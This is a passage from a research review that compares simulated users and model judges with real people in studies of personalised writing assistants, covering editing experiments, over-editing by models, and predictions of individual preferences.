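| Gao and colleagues, editing | 3 | Edit 20 summaries | Assigned | No |
| Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues | 16 | Pick the better text in 20 pairs per comparison | Assigned | No |
| Gröner and Chiou | 30 | Edit 10 summaries each | Assigned | Yes, in two of three groups |
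| Baumler and colleagues | 81 | Edit four drafts each | Own | No |

### The human checks in the original papers

Gao and colleagues recruited seven evaluators through their personal network and showed them pairs of summaries, one from CIPHER and the other from in-context learning or the oracle. For each pair, they told the evaluators to assume a preference for a certain style and asked which summary they liked better. Each of the two comparisons had 15 pairs, three for each type of document, and the summary with the most votes won the pair.

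CIPHER won 11 of the 15 pairs (73.3%) against in-context learning. If the two methods were equally good, CIPHER would still win 11 or more pairs about 6% of the time, so the evidence is modest. The paper gives CIPHER a win rate of 23.7% against the oracle. Fifteen majority votes cannot yield that number, since three wins would be 20% and four would be 26.7%. Nor can the 105 individual votes, although 25 of them would come close, at 23.8%. The figure may be a misprint for 26.7%. Either way, the oracle won most of the pairs, as the simulation would predict.

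Three people also received 20 summaries to edit, some from CIPHER and some from the oracle, without knowing which was which. Like the simulated user, they had to leave a summary alone if it already fitted the given style. The total edit distance, averaged over the three editors, was 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle.

Comparing these totals with the simulated user's requires knowing how many texts each total covers. The editors left 76.7% of the oracle's texts unchanged. With 20 texts and three editors, that percentage is possible only if each method supplied ten texts and 23 of the 30 copies of the oracle's texts came back unchanged. The totals are presumably in tokens, since Gao and colleagues define edit distance that way for the simulation. If the totals are in characters instead, the editors changed even less.

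| Average tokens changed per summary | People | GPT-4 as the user |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | 21 | 165 |
| Oracle | 10 | 33 |
| CIPHER's cost divided by the oracle's | 2.2 | 5.0 |

The simulated user edited CIPHER's summaries about eight times as much as people did, and the oracle's more than three times as much. The comparison for CIPHER may be unfair, because the simulated average includes the early rounds, when CIPHER had learned little. The oracle does not learn, so this problem does not affect its average, but ten texts and three editors are a very small sample.

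People edited 40% of CIPHER's summaries and 23.3% of the oracle's. When they edited a summary, they changed an average of about 53 tokens for CIPHER (21.1 / 0.4) and 42 for the oracle (9.8 / 0.233). CIPHER's summaries therefore needed more editing overall mainly because people edited a larger share of them.

The human editors never saw drafts from an assistant that had learned nothing, so we can't tell how much CIPHER narrows the gap between no learning and the oracle when people do the editing. The human checks also covered only summaries, so CIPHER's most impressive result, the 78% on emails, comes entirely from GPT-4 acting as the editor.

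Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked 16 people, aged 19 to 58, to compare finished texts. Three of the participants were machine-learning researchers. The texts came from five runs on four of PLUME's nine preference lists, which makes 20 pairs per comparison. PROSE combined with in-context learning won 69.4% of the choices against in-context learning alone and 91.8% against CIPHER. (The paper calls the winner "PLUME+ICL" at this point, evidently a slip for PROSE.)

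These results match the PPCM scores in both order and spacing, as in-context learning scored close to the combined method and CIPHER scored far below it. The choices were probably easy because PLUME's preferences are so conspicuous. A reader can tell which of two emails is blatantly sarcastic, for example. The check also didn't include PROSE on its own, so it doesn't show whether people would rank PROSE below in-context learning, as the simulation did on average.

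### What a correct ranking leaves open

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues conclude that their human evaluation supports the synthetic one. It supports the synthetic evaluation's ranking of the methods, but a simulated user can rank methods correctly and still behave very differently from a person.

Suppose the simulated user changes 200 tokens per draft with method A, 100 with method B and 40 with method C. If people change a tenth as much, the order stays the same, but switching from A to C saves a person 16 tokens per draft instead of 160. If people instead leave any draft that needs fewer than 120 token changes unedited, they edit only A's drafts, and the difference between B and C disappears. A human check that compared only A with C would have confirmed the simulated ranking in both cases.

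The participants in these checks also saw only the results, after GPT-4 or GPT-4o had supplied every edit and completion that the assistants learned from. If people like the resulting summary, the assistant has probably learned the written preference, but it might have learned much less from edits made by those same people. Testing this requires people to replace the simulated user, so that the assistant's next draft depends on what they did with the last one.

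### Putting people in the loop

To compare simulated editors with people, Gröner and Chiou first ran a simulation in which GPT-4o played both assistant and user. It summarised 20 Wikipedia articles for each of four audiences: children watching television, a high-school class, managers, and young adults on social media. Three methods, each run three times per article and audience, produced 720 summaries.

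The methods were a baseline that never adapted, in-context learning from the user's last five revisions, and rolling preferences, which updated a written list of inferred preferences after each revision. The simulated user checked every draft before editing, as in PRELUDE.

Gröner and Chiou mainly report the BERTScore between each draft and its revision, which is higher when the user changes less. Both adaptive methods beat the baseline after a single example but then stopped improving. Neither helped with the summaries for managers, and in-context learning did worse than rolling preferences for the high-school class.

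For the second experiment, Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, 60 through the survey platform Prolific and 16 from a pool of undergraduates. Of the 64 who finished, they excluded 18 who had taken less than five minutes and another 16 who had not changed the first summary, which left 30. Each participant worked with one method and revised ten summaries for either children or managers. In the table, *p* is the probability that an improvement at least this large would arise by chance.

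| Method | People | Less editing on the last summary than on the first? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 | No significant change (*p* = 0.29) |
| In-context learning | 13 | No significant change (*p* = 0.31) |
| Rolling preferences | 8 | Yes (*p* = 0.003) |

Gröner and Chiou doubt that the improvement with rolling preferences is real. All eight participants in that group appeared to have cut sentences, with little or no rephrasing. The method needs an extra step to infer preferences, so these participants waited longer for each new page. The delay may have tired them or driven away the more careful ones. A tired editor changes less, which raises the BERTScore as a better draft would. Participants in the baseline group didn't edit less towards the end, so editing ten summaries was probably not exhausting in itself.

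They conclude that neither method gave people any benefit, in "direct contradiction" to the simulation.

### How people's edits differed from GPT-4o's

The differences in style were largest for the children's audience.

| Revised summaries for children | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 130 | 180 |
| Average length in tokens | 87.6 | 157.3 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.75 | 0.66 |
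| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 63.6 | 76.8 |

GPT-4o's revisions were almost twice as long as people's. Gröner and Chiou also describe their vocabulary as less varied, because a smaller share of their words were distinct. But this share normally falls as a text gets longer, since words like "the" repeat. Multiplying it by the average length gives very roughly 104 distinct words in a GPT-4o text and 66 in a person's. The lower share may therefore reflect length more than vocabulary.

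The instructions were to use words that were "not too advanced or complicated", and GPT-4o's texts were easier to read than people's. By that standard, the simulated user followed the instructions more thoroughly than people did, which would be welcome in an editor but is a problem in a simulation meant to match people. The differences in style were much smaller for managers.

One participant's first revision shows how a person who mostly cuts can mislead an assistant. The draft described NotebookLM, Google's research and note-taking tool, in the tone of a product announcement. The participant was supposed to make it exciting for children, but shortened it to two plain sentences about an "AI-driven product" that processes "different file types, including PDFs and Google Docs". The rolling-preferences method inferred eleven preferences from this revision. Some were reasonable, such as brevity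 and simpler words, but others included a "straightforward and factual tone" and a lack of imagery.

Both were properties of GPT-4o's draft that the participant had left in place. The prompt makes it easier to mistake them for preferences, because it instructs the model to infer preferences from the changes the user has "made (or not made)". An assistant that follows this list will write an even drier summary for the next children's programme. The mistake is less likely with a simulated user, because GPT-4o replaces almost everything that doesn't suit the audience.

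Even correct inferences were not always useful. In one case, the model noted that the user had shortened the summary significantly but did not record the length of either version. Later summaries did not get shorter.

Some participants put in far more effort, and the assistant still failed to learn from them. In the last round of the in-context learning condition, after nine earlier revisions, one of them received a summary of Emojli, a social network that allowed only emojis. The summary was still written for adults, mentioning "venture capital offers" and giving exact launch and closing dates. The participant rewrote it as a little story about "two funny YouTubers, Tom and Matt" and added 13 emojis.

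Before revising each draft, participants had also rated its suitability for the audience from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated with BERTScore at 0.37 and with edit distance at −0.32, so they account for only 10 to 14% of the variation in how much people changed the drafts. Some of the rest probably comes from differences in how willing people are to edit. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, for instance, researchers who said they could recognise AI-generated writing made edits about 63% larger than those who said they could not.

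The people agreed with the simulation on one point. They rated the drafts for managers 22.5 points higher than those for children and changed them less. GPT-4o's preference for its own style therefore does not fully explain the simulated user's satisfaction with unadapted summaries for managers.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The two experiments contradict each other less directly than Gröner and Chiou suggest, because they made a different comparison in each. In the simulation, they compared each adaptive method with the baseline after one example. With people, they compared the first summary with the last within each group. A test with 8 to 13 people per group could easily miss a moderate improvement, so the result for in-context learning is weak evidence that the method doesn't help people.

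The exclusions are a bigger problem. Gröner and Chiou removed everyone who left the first summary unchanged, which assumes that the first summary always needed editing. People often leave drafts alone, as the editors in Gao and colleagues' check showed. The rule therefore removed some of the people least like a diligent simulated user, and may well have understated the difference between people and GPT-4o.

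Gröner and Chiou repeated the analysis with these 16 people included, and again only rolling preferences showed an improvement. The degrees of freedom in this test imply that the rolling-preferences group grew from 8 to 15, so the rule had removed almost half of it. The paper reports *p* = 0.002 for the larger group, but the test statistic, *t*(14) = 2.24, corresponds to about 0.02. The simulation result for in-context learning contains a similar slip, since *t*(11) = −3.17 gives about 0.009 instead of the reported value below 0.001. Both results remain significant by the usual standard, but the evidence is weaker than the reported *p*-values suggest.

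The people and the simulated user didn't have quite the same task, either. People could read the original article, while GPT-4o revised the summary without it. For the children's audience, only people were told to include an open question. People were also told not to "take too long for each summary", which probably encouraged them to cut sentences instead of rewriting them. Giving GPT-4o the same instruction might have made it write less, but wouldn't have reproduced any effects of fatigue.

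The methods were simplified versions without retrieval, and the only model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results therefore don't show how well CIPHER or PROSE would work with people, or how well a newer model would work as the simulated user.

The simulation may have made the human experiment less informative. Gröner and Chiou reduced the number of summaries from 20 to 10 because the simulated users' edits had stopped producing improvements early. If people's edits contain less information about their preferences than simulated users' edits do, an assistant needs more edits to learn from, and ten summaries may not have been enough.

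They nevertheless defend simulation as a cheap way to choose between methods, prompts and audience descriptions before recruiting anyone. It helped them decide which conditions to keep in their own human experiment. For this purpose, a simulated user has to avoid rejecting methods that would work for people, but it doesn't have to predict how large the benefit will be. Both adaptive methods passed the simulation, so the study cannot show how often simulated users wrongly reject a method. Finding out would require testing some of the rejected methods on people, which researchers have little reason to do.

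### Over-editing in newer models

PRELUDE's yes-or-no check determines whether the simulated user edits a draft but doesn't limit how much the user changes. Several studies suggest that newer models still change more than a task requires.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models revised the same essays. University students wrote the 86 essays, about self-driving cars, in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student revised their essay after feedback from an expert. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku then revised the original essays with the same feedback, under instructions that ranged from a general revision to minimal edits.

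The researchers measured changes in meaning by converting each version of an essay into a vector. The students' revisions moved the essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in one shared direction, even when the prompt asked for only the necessary corrections. One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison.

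The students were revising their own work, and the models were not playing the students, so this isn't a direct test of simulated users. But it would be a serious problem for a test of personalisation if simulated users with different preferences all pushed drafts towards the same style, because an assistant could then reduce its edit cost by learning that style, without learning anything about an individual user.

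Researchers can measure over-editing more precisely in code, where they can know the smallest correct change in advance. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted bugs into the solutions to 400 programming problems and asked models to repair them. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote correct code. An instruction to preserve the original code reduced the average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. Larger models and more reasoning did not automatically bring the same gains, so researchers shouldn't expect a newer simulated user to stop over-editing by itself.

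*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) says that models tend to make sentences more fluent when asked only to correct errors, because they are trained to produce probable text and follow instructions flexibly. Benchmarks for this kind of grammar correction penalise a wrong change more than a missed error. PRELUDE doesn't penalise its simulated user, GPT-4, for unnecessary changes, and when GPT-4 replaces one suitable phrase with another, the edit counts against the assistant.

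Training can also reduce the problem. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) studied edits that make arguments more appropriate for a discussion. People tended to make self-contained changes that preserved the meaning, while models scattered their changes and often altered the meaning. The researchers trained a model to suggest single-sentence edits that a writer could accept or reject separately. Over several rounds, these edits made the arguments nearly as appropriate as a complete rewrite did.

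Such a model could serve as the simulated user's editor. An easier first step would be to add an instruction such as "change only what the preference requires" to the editing prompt and see whether the ranking of the assistants changes. Neither would reproduce a person's decision to leave a mediocre draft alone.

### Editing towards one's own style

Baumler and colleagues asked people to make drafts sound like themselves, without assigning them any preferences. They recruited 100 participants and excluded those who did not finish or who edited none of the drafts, a less strict rule than Gröner and Chiou's. The remaining 81 each wrote two texts without help and edited four drafts that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from details they supplied.

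To measure style, Baumler and colleagues used a model that converts a text into a vector meant to capture how its author writes. Given one of a participant's two unaided texts, the model picked out the other from 81 candidates 45% of the time, against about 1% by chance. The model therefore captures some of what is individual about a person's writing, but far from all of it.

Editing moved the drafts towards the participant's own style more than towards other participants' styles, so edits are evidence of individual taste. But different participants' edited texts still resembled each other more than they resembled those participants' own unaided writing, because most people left the same features of the model's style in place. Participants removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts. They almost always kept words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were much more common in the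 drafts than in unaided writing.

An assistant should be cautious about assuming that a person wants everything they leave in a draft. Participants may not have noticed the features they left in, or may not have minded them. Their sense of how much a text sounded like them correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24). Removing the remaining em dashes might not make the user any more satisfied.

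Some edits carried information that a simulated user would be unlikely to supply. One participant added two lines to a draft, misspelling a word and leaving out the space after two of the commas. These lines raised the draft's measured similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the apparent errors, the similarity fell to 0.70. The participant had also left out spaces after commas in unaided writing, so this was a habit, deliberate or not. GPT-4, prompted with a list of style preferences, would probably punctuate correctly.

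The study is limited because participants wrote their unaided texts for different tasks from the ones they edited, and because they invented the details, so the apologies and wedding vows had no real recipients. It also had no simulated users, but Baumler and colleagues have published the texts, so other researchers could give a model a participant's two unaided texts, have it edit the same four drafts, and compare its edits with the participant's.

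Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, even though they had supplied the details themselves. Such corrections are common in professional use. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined notes from 30,000 medical encounters, drafted by an AI product and edited by clinicians. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain something the model's input didn't support, such as a test result the clinician knew about from elsewhere. If an assistant treats every edit as a preference, it could learn to invent such details.

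PRELUDE's simulated user makes almost no edits of this kind, and Jeong and colleagues point out that real editing behaviour did not inform its design. They based their own simulated edits on documents that clinicians had written. GPT-5.5 revised a model's draft of a hospital discharge summary in two steps, first to match the content of the clinician's summary for the same patient and then to match its style. A panel of nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits, with three reviewers for each, and found all 25 reasonable by majority vote.

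However, a simulated editor can make reasonable individual edits and still edit too much. This simulated clinician keeps revising until the draft matches the whole reference, whereas the physicians mentioned earlier changed a median of 9% of the words in their AI-drafted notes.

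## Predicting what a particular person will prefer

The simulated clinician had a real clinician's finished summary to work towards. A simulated user that represents a particular person normally has no such target, so it has to predict the person's reaction to a new text from other information about them. Most tests of this use simulated raters, which are models given information about a real person and asked to predict which text that person prefers or how they answer a question. Researchers then compare the prediction with the person's actual response.

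### What counts as a good prediction

A simulated user that follows a written preference has the whole preference in its prompt, but information about a real person is always incomplete and, like a demographic persona, may be irrelevant to the choice. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call this problem persona sparsity. A model can also read too much into a long history. When Zhang and colleagues had a model extract lasting traits from people's chat logs, more than half of the traits that annotators questioned were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French".

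People are also inconsistent. How often a person repeats their own choice is a useful benchmark for a simulated rater's accuracy, but it isn't a strict upper limit. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of picking the shorter of two summaries, independently each time. If they see the same pair twice, their answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a simulated rater that always predicts the shorter summary will be right 90% of the time.

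The majority-class baseline always predicts the most common answer and ignores the person. If 70% of people prefer the same draft, a model can be right 70% of the time without having learned anything about anyone. A stricter version predicts each person's own most common answer.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and gave them several surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which measured their own consistency. The last column of the table is (accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), where 59.3 is the majority-class baseline and 79.5 is the participants'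 own consistency.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy (%) | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3 | 0% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5 | 100% |

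Some researchers instead divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency. On that measure, the demographic simulation scores 76%, one point above the 75% baseline of always guessing the most common answer. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions two earlier studies that reported 85% and 88% on this measure. Such figures are hard to interpret without the baseline.

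### Annotators who judge on a user's behalf

In the third stage of their study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether personalised chat responses were better than generic ones. They paired real users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with requests from a separate dataset. Three annotators had already decided which of each user's traits should affect the response. Five models then answered the requests with and without being given those traits.

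The same annotators saw 80 pairs of responses in random order. For each relevant trait, they rated their preference on a five-point scale, where 3 was neutral and 5 was a strong preference for the personalised response. This produced 1,101 ratings. The personalised response tied with or lost to the generic one in 54.6% of cases, but the average rating of 3.18 slightly favoured personalisation. The five models, acting as judges, gave average ratings between 3.41 and 4.02.

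The annotators did not agree closely with each other. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.325, and their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.310. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict human ratings, but these reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with the annotators. The untrained judges' correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest, although Zhang and colleagues write in the paper's text that the proprietary models did. Llama also had the most inflated average, so it was the worst at estimating how much personalisation helped, even though it was the best at ordering responses.

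These correlations look less poor next to what another person could achieve. The judges' figures compare them with the average of the three annotators. If annotators are interchangeable and correlate with each other at *r*, a fourth annotator should correlate with that average at

*r*√3 / √(1 + 2*r*)

which is about 0.44 when *r* is 0.325. The best judges are not far below this. Disagreement between annotators does not explain the inflated averages, though, and for comparing assistants these are the more serious problem.

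A simple model shows why. Suppose a simulated rater matches each person's choice with probability *q*, whichever assistant that person prefers, and that a share *s* of people prefer assistant A. The share of simulated raters who prefer A is then

*qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) = ½ + (2*q* − 1)(*s* − ½)

If *q* is 0.6 and 70% of people prefer A, 54% of the simulated raters will prefer A. A still wins, and a researcher can make up for the smaller margin by simulating more people. But if the raters' mistakes favour one assistant, simulating more people only makes a biased estimate more precise. Several of Zhang and colleagues' judges, for example, gave extra credit for openly mentioning a trait ("Given your interest in machine learning..."), although these mentions made almost no difference to the annotators.

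Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. In the second stage of the study, human annotators and models judged which traits were relevant to a request. The models agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.60) than the annotators did (0.43), but agreement between models and annotators was only 0.30. The annotators marked about 20% of traits as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%.

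The biggest limitation of these results is that the annotators were not the WildChat users, who never saw the responses and hadn't made the requests. An annotator who learned that a user was "creative" had to imagine what such a person would want from an answer about music theory, and the three annotators may have imagined different people. In a similar task, Dong and colleagues showed people the profile of a survey respondent and asked which of two answers that respondent had given. The majority vote of three outsiders was right in 63.3% of 300 cases, and GPT-4 in 62.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing an opinion is a different task from judging a text, but this is a reason to be careful with ratings made on someone else's behalf. The 54.6% shows that outsiders often saw no benefit in personalisation, but the users themselves might have seen more benefit or less.

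### Users who judge for themselves

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) consulted the users of MyScholarQA, their system for writing reports on scientific literature. The system infers a profile from papers the user has picked, proposes ways to tailor a report to that profile, and follows the proposals the user accepts.

In automatic tests with simulated users, a judge that saw the user's profile chose the tailored proposals over generic ones in 91–95% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote them. But when five researchers tried an early version of the system, they liked the tailored and generic proposals about equally often.

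In the main study, 21 computer science researchers each spent 90 minutes using the system with their own papers and questions. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Balepur and colleagues used the participants' reasons for disliking the rest to identify nine common errors that the automatic measures had missed. The errors included profiles that wrongly generalised from one paper to all the user's work, proposals that were too narrow, and reports that were vague or in the wrong format. Some reasons would be hard for any judge to detect from the text. For example, participants rejected certain proposals because they doubted that the system could carry them out.

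The researchers then tested whether four model judges could predict these reactions. For each kind of error, they matched every output that a user had disliked with two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one as similar in style as possible. The judges had the same material as the user, along with a definition of the error and six solved examples. Always predicting "liked" would have been right 66.7% of the time, and no judge did significantly better.

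This is stronger evidence than Zhang and colleagues' ratings, because each user was judging output made for them. But it does not show that the judges knew nothing. Consider a judge that recognises half of the disliked outputs and wrongly rejects a quarter of the liked ones. Its accuracy is

⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 0.75 = 66.7%

which is exactly the baseline, even though the judge rejects disliked outputs twice as often as liked ones. With enough data it could still help to compare two systems, but it could not decide whether a particular user would like a particular report. The participants disliked only about 280 outputs in all, spread over many kinds of error, so a judge would have needed a large advantage for the tests to detect it.

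Many of the complaints also concerned what the system said about the user's field or what it left out of a report. It might be easier for a judge to predict whether someone will like the tone of an email, but the study gives no reason to assume so.

### What information about a person adds

The judges in these studies had profiles, traits or research papers to work from. Dong and colleagues had already found in 2024 that profiles can add very little. They gave four models the profiles of real people and had them choose between two responses. GPT-4 did best, averaging 72.5% accuracy over four datasets. One dataset was unusually easy because one response in each pair plainly matched the profile, such as a choice between hiking and watching films for someone who loves the outdoors. GPT-4 scored 94.6% on that dataset and averaged 65% on the other three.

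On PRISM, the collection of chat ratings, GPT-4's accuracy was about 72.7% both with the full profile and with only its least important feature. GPT-4 was evidently predicting which response people in general would prefer. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that information about individuals hardly improved predictions on the same data.

Peng and colleagues tested much richer profiles (reported in Gupta, 2026, *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Science News). They built digital twins of 1,784 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, including personality tests and economic choices. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to interest in a job.

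To score accuracy, the researchers divided the difference between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
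|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Five hundred answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over no information, and by a statistically insignificant 0.002 over demographics. The correlation rose more, so the full profiles did help a little to tell people apart. Accuracy doesn't show this because a model can score well by giving everyone a typical answer. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, two of which are particularly relevant to personalisation. The twins differed too little from one another, and they relied on stereotypes, which is similar to Smith's finding that twins exaggerate group differences. The other three distortions are unequal accuracy across groups, ideological bias and excessive rationality.

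Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging. With interviews and surveys, their model closed two thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency. They used a recent model, and their task may also have been easier, because the interviews and the survey questions they predicted both covered people's lives and views on society. The interviews and surveys did not help the model predict behaviour in economic games with real money. Its average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt.

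HugAgent, a benchmark based on interviews with 54 people, shows a similar limit. According to 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the best models inferred people's current views with 78% accuracy but predicted their answers about new situations with only 69% accuracy. People matched their own earlier answers 86% of the time after two weeks. Longer interviews did not reliably improve the predictions about new situations, and made one model's predictions worse.

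If information works best when it resembles what the model has to predict, a simulated rater of writing should learn most from a person's earlier judgements of texts. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 professional annotators, who made 4,200 choices between pairs of chatbot responses. Half of the choices were about which response was more helpful and half about which was more harmless, and annotators could also answer "neutral".

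While the annotators worked, the interface recorded their clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Afterwards they watched a replay and explained their reasoning aloud. Four models then used one to eight of each annotator's earlier choices as examples to predict the rest. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over models and numbers of examples. Random guessing would score 33.

| Examples from the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
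|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Choices | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Choices and interface data | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Choices, interface data and explanations | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Choices and explanations | 50.5 | 53.7 |

For helpfulness, nearly all of the improvement came from the explanations, but for harmlessness, the choices alone accounted for more than half. The interface data lowered accuracy in every comparison, perhaps because the models received it as a raw list of events. Summaries of the events, such as the time someone spent on each response, might work better.

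The largest gain that He and colleagues emphasise is 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 48.2% to 58.1% when given eight choices and their explanations as examples. The same setting gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tested 64 settings on the same test choices and then picked this one. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 settings were significantly better than no examples on harmlessness, and none were on helpfulness.

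The improvement seems to depend on whose examples the model sees. In a comparison by He and colleagues, predictions based on an annotator's own examples were better than those based on other annotators' examples by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. With eight examples, the advantage was about 4 points on both tasks.

The simulated raters did less well against a baseline that always guesses each annotator's own most common answer. That guess would be right about 50% of the time for harmlessness and 47% for helpfulness, and on average the simulated raters were not significantly better. The recommended setting beat it by 8 to 9 points, but again had the advantage of being selected as the best of many. He and colleagues also point out that the models correctly predicted 36–37% of the choices in which an annotator disagreed with the majority, which a prediction based on the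 majority would always get wrong. But a random guess among three answers would be right 33% of the time.

Explanations are slow to collect. Annotators took just under a minute to make a choice and about five more to explain it, so eight explained choices take about three quarters of an hour. That may be acceptable for a panel of 30 people whom a research group will simulate many times. The annotators never judged the same pairs twice, so it is also unclear how much the predictions could still improve.

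### Neutral answers and abstaining

Models are bad at predicting when a person will have no preference between two texts. In a study by He and colleagues, annotators chose "neutral" in 44% of the harmlessness judgements and 31% of the helpfulness ones. Without examples, the models chose it in at most 4% of cases. With examples, they chose it in between 10% and 20%, still far less often than the annotators. Dong and colleagues likewise found that models rarely declared a tie when they had the option.

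This can make one draft appear to win when users overall favour neither. Suppose 40% of users do not care which of two drafts they get, and the rest are evenly divided. A simulated rater that picks the longer draft in every indifferent case will favour it 70% to 30%. Annotators who chose "neutral" more often were also harder to predict on helpfulness (a correlation of −0.89 with accuracy), so a simulated panel represents decisive people better than indifferent ones.

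A simulated rater may also not know what the person prefers, even if the person has a clear preference. Dong and colleagues therefore had the models state their certainty from 1 to 100 with each prediction. A researcher can then have the rater abstain below some threshold, which they set at 80. These are GPT-4's results on three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Certain cases | Accuracy when certain | Accuracy otherwise |
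|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (chat responses) | 120 of 991 | 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA (survey answers) | 480 of 3,015 | 80% | 60% |
| Empathetic Conversations (reactions to news) | 4 of 506 | 100% | 59% |

GPT-4 was more accurate when its certainty was high, but keeping only those cases would mean discarding 84–99% of the total. The certainty threshold also doesn't transfer between models. Command R+ met it on only two of the 3,015 survey answers, while GPT-3.5 met it on nearly all of them and was no more accurate on those than on the rest.

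On PRISM, GPT-4 was still certain in 92 cases, and right in 88% of them, when it had only the least important feature of each profile. Most of its certainty therefore had little to do with the person, and probably reflected pairs in which one response was better for almost anyone. A researcher who kept only the certain cases would keep those in which personalisation matters least. On the survey questions, by contrast, the number of certain cases fell from 480 to 10 when most of the profile was missing, so GPT-4's certainty there did depend on the profile. Anyone who lets a simulated rater abstain can check for this problem by removing the profile and seeing whether the rater remains certain.

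## Simulated users in conversation and assistants trained on them

A simulated rater judges a finished text once, but many people write with an assistant over several turns. They ask for a letter, read the draft, request a warmer opening, and then add a date they had forgotten to mention. A simulated user in such a conversation has to decide how much to say at once, how to react to each draft and when to stop, so it can differ from a real person in more ways than a simulated rater can.

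### Writing documents in SimulatorArena

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations between people and nine assistants. Of these, 450 were maths tutoring. In the other 459, 75 crowd workers wrote an email or letter, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. The writers picked a topic or brought their own, and answered at least six questions to gather their ideas. They then chatted with an assistant while a document beside the chat updated after every turn. Afterwards they rated the interaction and the final document from 1 to 10. They followed their own preferences, unlike the participants in most studies of simulated editors.

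GPT-4o then played each of these people. When it knew only the topic and some background, its messages averaged 124 words, compared with 33 for people. Dou and colleagues therefore gave it a profile of the person, with three parts:

- preferences for the document, such as tone or how an email should end
- 15 features of writing style, such as how often the person makes grammatical errors
- 13 features of interaction style, such as whether the person refines a text in small steps

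GPT-4o compared real conversations with simulated ones and listed the differences to find features that matter. It then filled in each person's profile from their real conversation.

A separate GPT-4o judge, not the simulated user, rated each simulated conversation on the scale people had used. Dou and colleagues adjusted the human ratings for how strict each person was, then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the judge's at three levels: single conversations, 27 groups (nine assistants by three types of document), and whole assistants.

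| Rank correlation with people's ratings | 459 conversations | 27 groups | 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interaction* | | | |
| No profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Message length only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| *Final document* | | | |
| No profile | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Message length only | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Full profile | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The paper's main claim is that profiles improve the correlation with human judgements by 26%, at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation. The 26% is a relative gain at the level of the 27 groups, and it matches the maths result, where the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77. For documents, it rose from 0.55 to 0.70, or about 29%. A simulated document conversation cost $0.10, and a real one cost $6.50.

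Telling GPT-4o only the range of the person's message lengths raised the correlation for the interaction ratings to 0.71, which was as good as giving it the full profile. The full profile was more useful for rating the final document.

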